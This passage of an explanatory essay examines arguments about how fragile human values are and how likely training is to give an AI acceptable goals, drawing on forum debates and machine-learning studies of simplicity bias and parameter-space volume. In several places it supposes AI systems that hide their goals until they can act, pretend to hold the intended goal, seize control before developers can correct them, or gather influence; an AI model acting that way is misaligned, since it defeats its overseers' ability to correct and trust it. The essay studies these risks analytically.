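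Dependence can also make the target smaller than the formula predicts, or even empty, if good settings of some features tend to go with bad settings of others. With ten features and *t* = 0.9, for instance, every goal might fail on exactly one feature. This could happen if an AI had a fixed amount of concern to divide among many values.

Features of an AI's values are likely to be right or wrong together if they have a common source. A commenter on the 2009 essay gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer whose function for evaluating positions had 8,000 parts. Nobody needs to preserve those parts, the commenter argued, because anyone who knows that the aim is to win at chess can work out equally good ones. Another commenter replied that the parts would be precious to a Deep Blue that cared about them for their own sake, and that human values are like this. The second commenter is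 right that one cannot recover human values from the "aim" of evolution, which would yield reproductive success as the goal. But people themselves could be the common source. An AI that learned many of its values from the same picture of what people want would tend to get them right together if the picture was accurate, and would get many wrong together if it was mistaken.

Yudkowsky himself proposed something similar. The abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short conference version of the paper, recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a starting point.

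### Losses that gains elsewhere can repay

Under the formula, a goal fails if a single feature is bad, however good the others are. To see how much this matters, suppose a goal has 100 independent features, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A strict rule requires every feature to reach the pass mark, while a lenient rule requires only the average to reach it, so a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another.

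| Pass mark | Share of goals if every feature must reach it | Share of goals if only the average must reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 8 in 10^31 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.6 | about 2 in 10^40 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10^100 | about 1 in 10^58 |

In the first row, the lenient rule raises the odds from practically impossible to even. In the last row, it improves them by a factor of 10^42, but they remain negligible because the average of 100 randomly drawn features is almost always close to 0.5. Letting strong features compensate for weak ones therefore gives a random draw a realistic chance only if people would accept an average of about 0.5. Critics are right to reject the strict rule on the grounds that values can partly substitute for each other. To refute the conclusion, they must also show either that a modest pass mark is enough or that the process that produces the values does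 better than chance on each feature.

Yudkowsky's position falls between the two rules, since he accepts that people could do without some values. If shortfalls in 95 of the 100 features could be compensated for and the other five were critical, those five would limit the target's share to about 3% at *t* = 0.5. The target would still be small, but far larger than 8 in 10^31.

### Are values like the digits of a telephone number?

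According to Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, Yudkowsky has used the example of a telephone number to discuss both human values and sudden jumps in ability. In the version about values, from the 2011 paper, a caller who dials nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly may not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him.

The telephone-number analogy works well against the assumption that a goal with 90% of the right ingredients will produce 90% of the value. But telephone numbers are an extreme case, because a near miss is no better than any other wrong number. If the correct digit is 7, dialing 8 reaches a stranger just as dialing 2 does. Most values can be slightly off. For example, someone can care a little less than average about novelty and still value it.

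MIRI's 2013 version of the example describes aliens who share almost all human values but whose setting for boredom is "much lower", so that they might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience. This is a difference of degree, unlike a wrong digit in a telephone number, and its effect depends on how boredom works. Suppose the best experience is worth 100 points, the next best is worth 99, and every repetition reduces an experience's worth by a fixed percentage. With a reduction of 0.1%, the mind moves on after 11 repetitions, and with a reduction of 0.0001%, it moves on after about 10,000. Only a reduction of exactly zero makes it repeat the same experience forever. If boredom wears off with time, however, a mind with a weak version might rotate among a few favourites and never try anything else. Weakening boredom is therefore a different error from removing it, and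 the harm it does depends on details that the telephone analogy leaves out.

Errors in relative weights can also cause losses that vary by degree. Cross and colleagues give an example in which people value 2*a* + *b* while an AI values *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 1, people would choose all *a* and get a value of 2. The AI chooses all *b*, which gives people a value of 1, half of their best. If instead the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 1, the AI's choice gives people 80% of their best value. The AI has the same wrong goal in both cases, but it does less damage when its best option includes both *a* and *b*.

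MIRI also describes a kind of goal, *indirect normativity*, for which near misses might be harmless. An AI with this goal works out the right thing to do by modelling what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. If two projects both did this correctly but one had researchers who were 20% nicer, MIRI thought the results might be about equally good. A small error in a list of values can therefore have very different consequences from a small error in the researchers' intentions. The telephone number analogy doesn't show which kind of error training would make, and from 2011 onward Yudkowsky and his critics argued over how near to the ideal a goal has to be.

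## 2011 to 2022: how close a goal must come to be acceptable

The LessWrong Wiki illustrates fragility with a hypothetical 1,000-byte exact definition of worthwhile happiness. An AI that has only 950 of the bytes might create none of the value rather than 95% of it. This example measures closeness by how much text two goals share. *On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, argues that values are fragile only while somebody is writing them down, and that a complete utility function can tolerate some kinds of error quite well.

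The post's toy model has a friendly utility function U with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. U equals the lowest of the hundred component scores, so an AI that maximizes it cannot neglect any of them. V is the same function without autonomy. Suppose an AI has 10,000 units of resources, and each unit it spends on a component raises that component's score by 1. If it maximizes U, it spends 100 units on every component and U is 100. If it maximizes V, it spends about 101 units on each of the other 99 components and nothing on autonomy. V rises by 1% and U falls to zero.

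Now suppose the AI maximizes U + W, where W can reward anything at all but always lies between 0 and 1. If W rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the AI spends its first 50 units on paperclips, the AI will make them, since they cost half a point of U and earn a full point of W. U is then 99.5. If the same point of W costs 200 units, the AI makes no paperclips, because it would lose two points of U. No choice of W can cost people more than one point. Let *a* be the best outcome according to U, and *b* the outcome that the AI chooses. Then

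U(b) + W(b) ≥ U(a) + W(a)

U(b) ≥ U(a) − [W(b) − W(a)] ≥ U(a) − 1

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives a more extreme example of a small edit. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes its description by roughly one bit and produces the worst outcome an optimizer can reach.

| Change to U | Size of the edit | Largest gap between old and new function | U after the AI maximizes the new function |
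|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out autonomy | one item in a hundred | about 101 | 0 |
| Add a minus sign | one symbol | 200 | 0 |
| Add the bounded term W | possibly millions of bytes | at most 1 | at least 99 |

Whether a goal is "near" human values therefore depends on how one measures distance, and the length of the edit is a poor guide to the harm. The largest difference between the two functions on any outcome is a better guide, because if they never differ by more than ε, an AI that maximizes one loses at most 2ε by the standard of the other.

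The average gap can be misleading. Suppose a learned goal agrees with U on all but one of a million outcomes, and gives that one a score of 1,000 where U gives it zero. The average gap is only 0.001, and a test on a thousand random outcomes would miss the error 99.9% of the time. An AI that maximizes the learned goal will still pick that outcome if it can.

Some readers thought the toy model made omissions look more harmful than they are. One pointed out that the world economy produces plenty of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it, so an AI might produce autonomy as a by-product. The reply was that industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. As with the content recommender in the previous section, the loss also depends on how the scores combine. If U were their average, people would lose nothing when V was maximized.

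### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky's boredom example and the missing autonomy both involve leaving something out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, doubts that training would produce such omissions. She compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose looks wrong at once, but only a child drawing from memory would forget the nose, and image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She shows eight generated portraits that she did not select for quality, though she says she once saw one with a face of neon green goo. She suggests that leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan for giving AI its goals in 2009.

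A learned goal is more likely to be slightly off in many places, and Grace finds it hard to say what slight error would be a catastrophe. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy. Her most worrying example is an AI that concludes from people's inaction that they want the world to stay as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it. Another possible example is the restaurant AI in the previous section, which cares about the right things but trades them off at the wrong rate. Neither example shows how large an error training would make.

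Grace also argues that the target is larger than talk of "human values" suggests. People would probably disagree somewhat even after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region of possible goals, and an AI with goals in that region would be no worse on average than leaving the future to other humans. A wider region contains goals that society can keep in check with incentives, as it does with most people of bad character, though she expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* adds that an AI might understand ethics well enough to be safe without understanding it well enough to make the world much more enjoyable, so the target is much bigger if safety is enough.

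The comparison with faces has a weakness, because a generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer would search for the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get noise and meaningless fine patterns. So a system that is accurate on typical cases can still be wrong about the extreme cases that an optimizer seeks out. This matters less for an AI that imitates good examples than for one that searches for the highest score.

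The LessWrong Wiki warns that examples of human values may not contain the distinctions needed to define those values fully, whereas nearly every photograph of a face shows that faces have noses. For instance, records of human life contain few cases that would show an AI how to treat a simulated person.

A more basic objection is that learning a concept is different from adopting it as a goal. A swindler may understand exactly what an elderly victim wants and not care. In the comments on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post on LessWrong, one participant wrote that no mechanism common to all AI designs makes an AI adopt the goals it models. Grace allows for a version of this objection. She calls the distance between an AI's goal and the human one *d*, and expects it to shrink with more data, but says *d* could be almost anything if the AI merely pretends to have the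 intended goal. Her comparison with faces is good evidence that networks can represent intricate human concepts, but much weaker evidence about *d*, which depends on what the AI pursues.

### Errors in a goal and errors in training

Fragility is how much worse the outcome becomes when one thing changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Yudkowsky considers changes to the finished goal of a powerful optimizer, while Grace considers small errors in what a network learns from data. In the toy model, deleting one of a hundred items from a finished goal ruined the outcome, but deleting one in a hundred photographs from a large training set would hardly change the faces a generator produces, because the remaining photographs contain much the same information. So finished goals may be fragile even if training is robust. The reverse is also possible, if a few badly chosen rewards push a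 network from one proxy goal to another.

A *quantilizer*, a proposed design for a milder optimizer, picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the top one. Given the same wrong goal, a maximizer would choose the one disastrous outcome every time, while a quantilizer picking from the best 1% of the million outcomes would choose it once in 10,000 choices.

People may also be able to correct an error before it does much damage. The same commenter on *On the fragility of values* compares two ways of taking down a long number. It is hard to memorize the whole number before writing it down, but easy to write each digit as one hears it and ask for corrections. Training resembles the second method if developers can see their mistakes and the AI accepts changes. Success then depends on whether corrections arrive faster than the AI gains influence, which the size of the target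 does not determine. Developers would lose the chance to correct an AI that seized control quickly, or hid its goal until it could.

### Do limited goals enlarge the target?

The target also grows if many possible goals give an AI no reason to take over. This was the main dispute in the discussion under the post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. One participant defended the claim that the "vast majority" of possible minds would lead to doom. The post's author replied that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher well known for his writing on AI risk, had claimed only "a wide range", and that the stronger claim leaves out *bounded* goals, which an agent can satisfy without gaining ever more control over the world.

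The defender argued that every goal people had imagined for a superintelligence proved catastrophic once they worked through the details. Even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" seemed to fail. A maximizer could always raise its chance of success, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by checking again or building a better guard for the plate. This AI's score can never exceed 1, but it still has a use for more resources, so a limit on the score is not enough. The AI would also have to stop when the result was good enough.

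The author replied that the strawberry example shows only that nobody knows how to express the goal as a simple utility function that is safe to maximize. People adopt goals like this all the time without causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows how to put a simple utility function into an AI either, so there is no obvious reason to treat such functions as the normal case.

The defender suspected that people can safely be given small tasks because they share human values. In the defender's thought experiment, you wake up in a giant robot's body on a distant planet, where careless aliens order you to put a berry on a plate. You could easily take over their computers and rescue your friends on Earth, so the defender thought you would not bother with the berry. This is a fair reason to be wary of giving a small task to an agent that already has large ambitions. It does not show that an agent must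 have such ambitions, because the person in the robot brought them from Earth.

The defender also compared goals to planets. Nobody has seen the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy, but one can be confident that its map does not look like Earth's, even though planetary surfaces do not form at random. The author objected that nobody understands the space of goals well enough to say that everything outside a "very small region" leads to disaster. In the author's view, the argument is circular because it assumes that goals are by default unbounded and concerned only with consequences, then concludes that other goals are hard to get. The defender did not accept the charge but admitted that it might be right, and gave even odds that people had taken the classic arguments too far.

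The charge seriously weakens premise 2. If 1% of the million goals in the earlier example were bounded and harmless, the target would contain at least 10,000 goals instead of 10. A uniform draw would still miss it about 99 times in 100, so a critic who relies on counting needs bounded goals to be common. It also isn't enough for only some of an AI's goals to be bounded. An AI whose goals are a tidy house and as many paperclips as possible can tidy the house with few resources and devote the rest to paperclips.

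Short time limits on an AI's goals might also make takeover less attractive. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend it raising money for better chess lessons. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so developers may have little incentive to train AIs with very distant goals. This is less reassuring if an AI could take control within a few years. Her outline of the case for AI risk includes an AI that maximizes company revenue and serves the company well for a while before it starts gathering influence.

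### Other people's values

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if slightly different values are ruinous under extreme optimization, other people's values might be ruinous too. He finds the best formal support for fragility in *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two utility functions can agree closely over familiar situations but diverge when an optimizer searches a far larger space. The best outcome under one function may then be no better than a random outcome under the other. His version of the argument sets no minimum on how much the functions must differ, so it applies to any two people whose values are not exactly alike.

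Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a perfect life inside a simulation. Yudkowsky used both as examples of lost value, so on his view these friends might be as bad as paperclip maximizers if they kept these opinions after reflection. Classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness as well as reduce suffering, agree with negative utilitarians about most everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith extends the reasoning to a person who reads a book, changes slightly, and can no longer trust their later self with the future.

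He does not accept this conclusion, and thinks that many people would create something far better than paperclips. One could avoid the conclusion by holding that people's values converge on reflection, but he regards that as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. One could also accept that some differences in values do little harm even under strong optimization. This second option would help Grace's argument, since her region of human values is reassuring only if most of the values in it are tolerable to people who hold others in it. It would not show that an AI's goal lies in the region, or that the tolerable differences extend far beyond it.

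There is little direct evidence of how close a goal must come to be acceptable, because no human has ever had the power to optimize the whole future. People with different values live together partly through laws and checks on one another's power. Carlsmith points out that, because of these limits, they don't have to find out what each would do as a superintelligent dictator.

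## 2017 to 2026: which networks training tends to find

No developer picks an AI's goal at random, but every training run starts with randomly drawn parameters, which gradient descent then adjusts. From 2017 onwards, machine-learning researchers measured how the random draw and gradient descent affect what a network is likely to learn to do. Most wanted to know why neural networks work so well, and they studied small networks that sort pictures or apply simple rules. Their results bear on premise 3 because they show how far, and in which direction, training can depart from a uniform draw.

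### Drawing parameters and drawing functions

A network's parameters determine its *function*, the output it gives for every possible input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the *parameter-function map* as the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so choosing parameters uniformly at random makes some functions far more likely than others.

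A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, so a uniform draw of functions would give each a 6.25% chance. Drawing the three parameters w₁, w₂ and b evenly between −1 and 1 gives very different chances.

| Function | Chance |
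|---|---|
| Always 1 | 27.1% |
| Always 0 | 27.1% |
| Each of ten others, such as "copy the first input" | 4.2% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 0 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0 |
| 1 only if the inputs match | 0 |

The neuron is 13 times as likely to always output 1 as to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. No setting lets it detect whether the inputs differ.

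For functions, at least, the initial distribution also avoids some of the arbitrariness of earlier attempts to measure the space of minds. To train a network, engineers have to choose a distribution for the starting parameters, and that choice gives every function a definite probability before training begins.

### Networks that could memorize but didn't

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a perfect training score is weak evidence of what function a network has learned. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned every label, but it scored 9.78% on new photographs, no better than guessing. The same network, trained on the true labels, scored 85.75% on new photographs.

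The network could therefore represent functions that fit the training photographs and fail on all others, but training on true labels did not produce such a function. CIFAR10 has 10,000 test photographs, and all 10^10,000 ways of labelling them are compatible with a perfect training score. If training picked one of these labellings uniformly at random, the chance of scoring 85.75% or better would be below 1 in 10^6,800.

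Engineers have techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, but these do not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues got 89.05% accuracy using two of them, only about three points more than with none. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for classical learning theory, which expects methods to perform well on new data when they can learn only a limited range of functions. Networks that can learn random labels have no such limit, so something must favour some functions over others among the many they can learn. Critics of counting arguments later cited the same puzzle against predictions of scheming.

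### A prior that favours simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied untrained networks. Their main example had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The researchers randomly sampled up to ten billion settings of the parameters and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, although if every function had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than 1 in 10^18.

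The frequencies fitted a simple rule, in which the function in place *r* on the list, from most to least common, has a probability of about

1 / (88.7 × r)

If the rule holds for the whole list, the most common function would turn up about once in 89 draws and be about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only the top of the list. Roughly half of all the probability would fall on the top 2^64 functions. These are only about 1 in 18 billion billion of all the functions, but there are still about 18 billion billion of them, so a prior can be extremely far from uniform and still leave a great many possibilities open.

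The common functions were simple ones, whose tables of outputs compress well. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. A result from the theory of information led Valle Pérez and colleagues to expect it:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of the function f, and a and b are constants for a given kind of network. The upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. A simple function can still be rare, because this is only an upper limit. The bias helps with practical tasks because the patterns people want networks to learn usually have some structure. When the researchers trained their network on complex, random-looking functions, it did badly on new cases.

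A bias towards simplicity could make training either more or less likely to find goals that match human preferences. According to MIRI's complexity thesis, human preferences have no short description, which would make them improbable under a prior that favours simplicity. Yudkowsky and Soares's indirect goal, "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", is short in English. But the bias depends on how easily a particular network can represent a goal, not on the goal's length in English or as a computer program, and nobody has measured how easily networks represent different goals.

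### Does gradient descent keep the bias?

An untrained network's tendencies would matter little if gradient descent overrode them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient descent with a much cruder procedure: draw parameters at random, discard the network if it makes any mistake on the training set, and repeat until one makes none. If S is the training set, the probability that this procedure ends with a function f that fits it is

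P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule with a pass-or-fail test. The test eliminates functions that fail, but it leaves the relative odds of the survivors exactly where the prior put them.

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. Mingard and colleagues used it to train between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, recorded how each network labelled a set of test items, and counted how often each pattern of labels appeared. The counts closely tracked their estimates of P(f | S) for several kinds of network, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalize, and that the optimizer and batch size have smaller effects.

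The crude procedure was far too slow to run on these tasks, so they estimated its results with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Every task also had just two possible labels. A "smaller effect" in this setting could still matter for AI safety. The probabilities they compared varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a tenfold discrepancy would be barely visible, but in the earlier example of a million goals, it could raise the chance of an acceptable goal from 5% to 50%.

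In the 2023 conference paper *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran the crude procedure, which they called guess-and-check, on tasks small enough to allow it. With few training examples, it did about as well on new cases as SGD. They proposed what became known as the *volume hypothesis*, that networks generalize well because solutions that generalize well fill more of parameter space than solutions that don't. If so, almost any method that reaches a perfect training score would probably find a solution that generalizes well.

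### One chance in 10^(360 million)

Guess-and-check would be hopeless for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated its chance of success for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters.

They start from the trained network (the anchor) and move away from it in a straight line through parameter space until the network's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount. The points they can reach this way, in all directions, form a neighbourhood around the anchor. Its *local volume* is the probability that a draw from the initial distribution lands inside it. For Pythia, they measured behaviour by the network's next-token probabilities and limited the average divergence to 0.01, which lets a typical token's probability change by roughly 14%.

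Nobody can check every direction, so they sample some at random and search along each for the distance *r* at which the limit is reached. In a space of *n* dimensions,

volume ∝ average of r^n over all directions

The exponent makes ordinary sampling unreliable. With 31 million dimensions, a direction that extends just 1% further than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A few very long directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

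Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a line drawn from the centre in a random direction typically leaves the region after about 1.4 units, because it points partly along the short axes. A volume estimate based on typical directions would therefore be too low by about 850 orders of magnitude.

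Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for this in the average. They found those directions from records that Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps during training. Large overestimates are very unlikely because the estimate is correct on average and can't be negative. For example, the chance that it is too high by a factor of 10^100 is at most 1 in 10^100. So they could treat a higher estimate as a better one, though they don't know how far below the truth even their best estimates are.

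The estimate for Pythia 31M is about one chance in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Narrowing the possibilities that far would take about 1.2 billion halvings. The estimate covers only the neighbourhood of one anchor, and other regions contain networks that behave identically. For example, rearranging 1,000 neurons within a layer, together with their connections, gives about 4 × 10^2567 equivalent networks. Counting all of them would remove only about 2,600 of the 360 million zeros.

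Training reached Pythia all the same. A tiny share of the initial distribution is therefore no evidence that training will miss.

One can fairly object to the exact figure because the researchers drew their neighbourhood around wherever training happened to end up. Any shuffled pack of cards is in an order that had about one chance in 8 × 10^67, and nobody is surprised. But people wanted a network that could predict text before they trained one, and training routinely produces such networks, though random draws would practically never do so.

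It can do so because gradient descent works through small improvements, like the evolution of proteins in Gyges's example. But if two networks with different goals score equally well, there is no slope in the score for gradient descent to follow from one to the other.

### Two regions that fit equally well

Suppose that only two regions of parameter space fit the training data perfectly. A random draw of parameters lands in region A with probability 10^−1000 and in region B with probability 10^−1003. If training works like guess-and-check, as the Bayesian picture says it roughly does, then

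P(A) / P(B) = 10^−1000 / 10^−1003 = 1,000

Training ends in A about 99.9% of the time. Dividing both volumes by another 10^(300 million) would not change the odds, because only their ratio matters. If the networks in A have acceptable goals and those in B do not, the developers can be fairly confident of getting a network with acceptable goals. If the reverse is true, their chance of getting one is about one in a thousand. They cannot work out which case they are in from how small the target is or from training's success at reaching small targets.

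Real training may not follow volume so faithfully. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two factors:

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

A region's density is how often training ends at a typical point in it, relative to how often the initial draw would land there. If A and B have equal densities, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. If B's density is a thousand times A's, perhaps because the slopes lead many starting points into B, the odds are even. If it is a million times A's, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of B.

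Scherlis and Belrose think the density probably doesn't depend only on the loss, partly because gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. They find it more plausible that volume governs the choice between whole basins, or at least that differences in volume usually outweigh differences in density. Their own method could not detect the example's gap of three orders of magnitude, because individual samples of a network's volume differ by thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude.

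They did detect a much larger gap. They trained one image network on CIFAR10 in the usual way and "poisoned" another by also rewarding bad performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended up with a smaller local volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps. The final result matches the volume hypothesis's prediction, but it doesn't show that ordinary training avoids such networks because their volume is small.

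### Random networks against trained ones

A more direct test is to compare trained networks with random ones that happen to fit the data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiments and found that the earlier comparison was flawed because its result depended on the choice of starting parameters. They used 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection, and produced 2,000 networks by each method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting parameters, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting parameters, SGD scored 96.3% and guess-and-check did no better than before.

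The original starting parameters were so large, and the network's outputs so extreme, that the loss and its slopes almost vanished as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. SGD then stopped improving the network. Guess-and-check was unaffected, since multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit the network chooses. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted all the training images, and SGD nearly always made them better at classifying new images. In this setting, gradient descent had a useful bias of its own.

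*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion with methods that physicists developed to simulate molecules. They estimated how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance in four tasks. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, according to the journal version of April 2026, and in one task it faded when the layers were 1,000 neurons wide.

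In June 2026, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko proposed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of training data explains the conflict. Guess-and-check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples, because a random rule has only one chance in 2^32, or about 4 billion, of matching 32 two-way labels. They instead took a random walk through the possible networks, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering each combination needs shows how many networks have it. To make the space finite, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1.

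The experiments tested three network designs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 30, 300 or 600 training examples in ten categories. Each cell below gives the percentage of new images that three kinds of network classified correctly: the typical random network with a perfect training score, a network trained by gradient descent on the full training set, and one trained by SGD.

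| Data and training examples | Base design | Deeper design | Wider design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
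| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base design on MNIST, full gradient descent's lead falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Most of the narrowing happens between 30 and 300 examples, and in a few cases the gap is wider again at 600. Gradient descent is ahead in every cell of the table, so it shows no advantage for random networks like the one Yang and colleagues reported.

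How much the gap narrows depends on the measure. With 30 examples, the typical random network of the base design makes 1.7 times as many mistakes on MNIST as the one trained by full gradient descent, and with 600 examples it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation either. Pakman and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues used large samples, but in their MNIST test Yang and colleagues trained on only 250 images. That is within the range where Pakman and colleagues found random networks well behind. The network in that test had only 362 parameters, compared with about 76,000 in the base design, so the amount of data per parameter may matter more than the total amount.

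The effects of a network's width and depth are also unsettled. Peleg and Hein found that more width helped SGD but not random networks, and that more depth hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proves that in a simplified model, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, random networks mostly improved with width, while depth had mixed effects. Anyone using these results to predict how a leading language model will behave has to choose which trend to extend.

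### When the best solution is hard to find

Even a strong bias towards large regions would not always favour the solutions people want. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of the same data. One of their simple networks classified 97.7% of new digits correctly after training on all 60,000 MNIST images, and 67.5% after training on 60. The network trained on all the images also fits those 60, but training on the 60 alone never found it.

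When the researchers judged fit by the 60 images alone, the better network occupied a much smaller region. It was at a *sharp minimum*, where small changes to the parameters quickly raise the loss. As they added images, nearly all the regions shrank, but those of the worse networks shrank faster, until a region that had been relatively small was the largest left. Extra data with wrong labels shrank the regions even more, which suggests that most sharp minima are bad and only a few are very good.

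More images helped because they exposed the mistakes made by networks in the larger regions. More training would correct an AI's goal in the same way only if it included situations where the wrong goal scored worse. A thousand more barns of the same kind would not be enough for the barn-painting AI.

The pattern did not always hold in two other tasks, separating points on a spiral and doing arithmetic with remainders. In these, training sometimes ended in a region smaller than others that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind may add up to a large total volume. In the arithmetic task, longer training greatly improved performance on new problems while the volume around the network steadily fell. So even if total volume guides training, training need not end in the largest single region.

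### From functions to goals

None of these experiments measured a goal. A network that sorts digits computes a function, but it does not steer toward anything across different situations. The researchers could judge each function by its accuracy because they had the correct labels for the test images, and no such labels exist for goals. Extending their results to goals would require a second map, from functions to goals, and a way to tell which goal a network has when different goals would produce the same behaviour in every available test.

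Test accuracy can hide differences even between very simple networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two groups of networks that had learned arithmetic with remainders and seemed to generalize well. Researchers found one group by sampling from large regions of parameter space and produced the other by ordinary training. They then made both groups memorize new, noisy data. The first group still got about 95% of the original test problems right, and the second only about 75%. The experiment measured robustness rather than goals, but it shows that the method used to find a network can affect properties that the usual test does not detect.

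Scale is another obstacle. The largest network in the study by Pakman and colleagues had 151,862 parameters. Estimating the volumes for one network of that size took 606 hours, with 910 million steps per random walker. Llama 3.1 405B has more than two million times as many parameters.

These studies also begin with random parameters, whereas post-training begins with a base model. The result of post-training depends on which regions are easy to reach from the base model, and how often random parameters land in a region may be a poor guide to that. A region that random parameters would practically never hit could be close to a network that has already trained on a large part of the internet.

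## 2023: the reply that human data narrows the range of goals

Before post-training begins, a base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives this as one of several reasons to expect that the minds people can build will resemble each other and humans. Pope put the chance of doom from AI at around 5%. He was replying to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky again described the 2008 diagram, this time as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, as alike as cars of the same make in slightly different colours.

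### Pope's four steps

Pope starts with the geometry of data. A black-and-white photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. But if a fixed camera photographs a teapot on a turntable in steady light, a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines the picture, so all the possible photographs lie on a loop in that space. Real data are messier, but Pope says they almost always cluster on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. He compares their shape to a sparse hairball with vast gulfs between the strands. He expects the minds that people could build in the near future to cluster in the same way.

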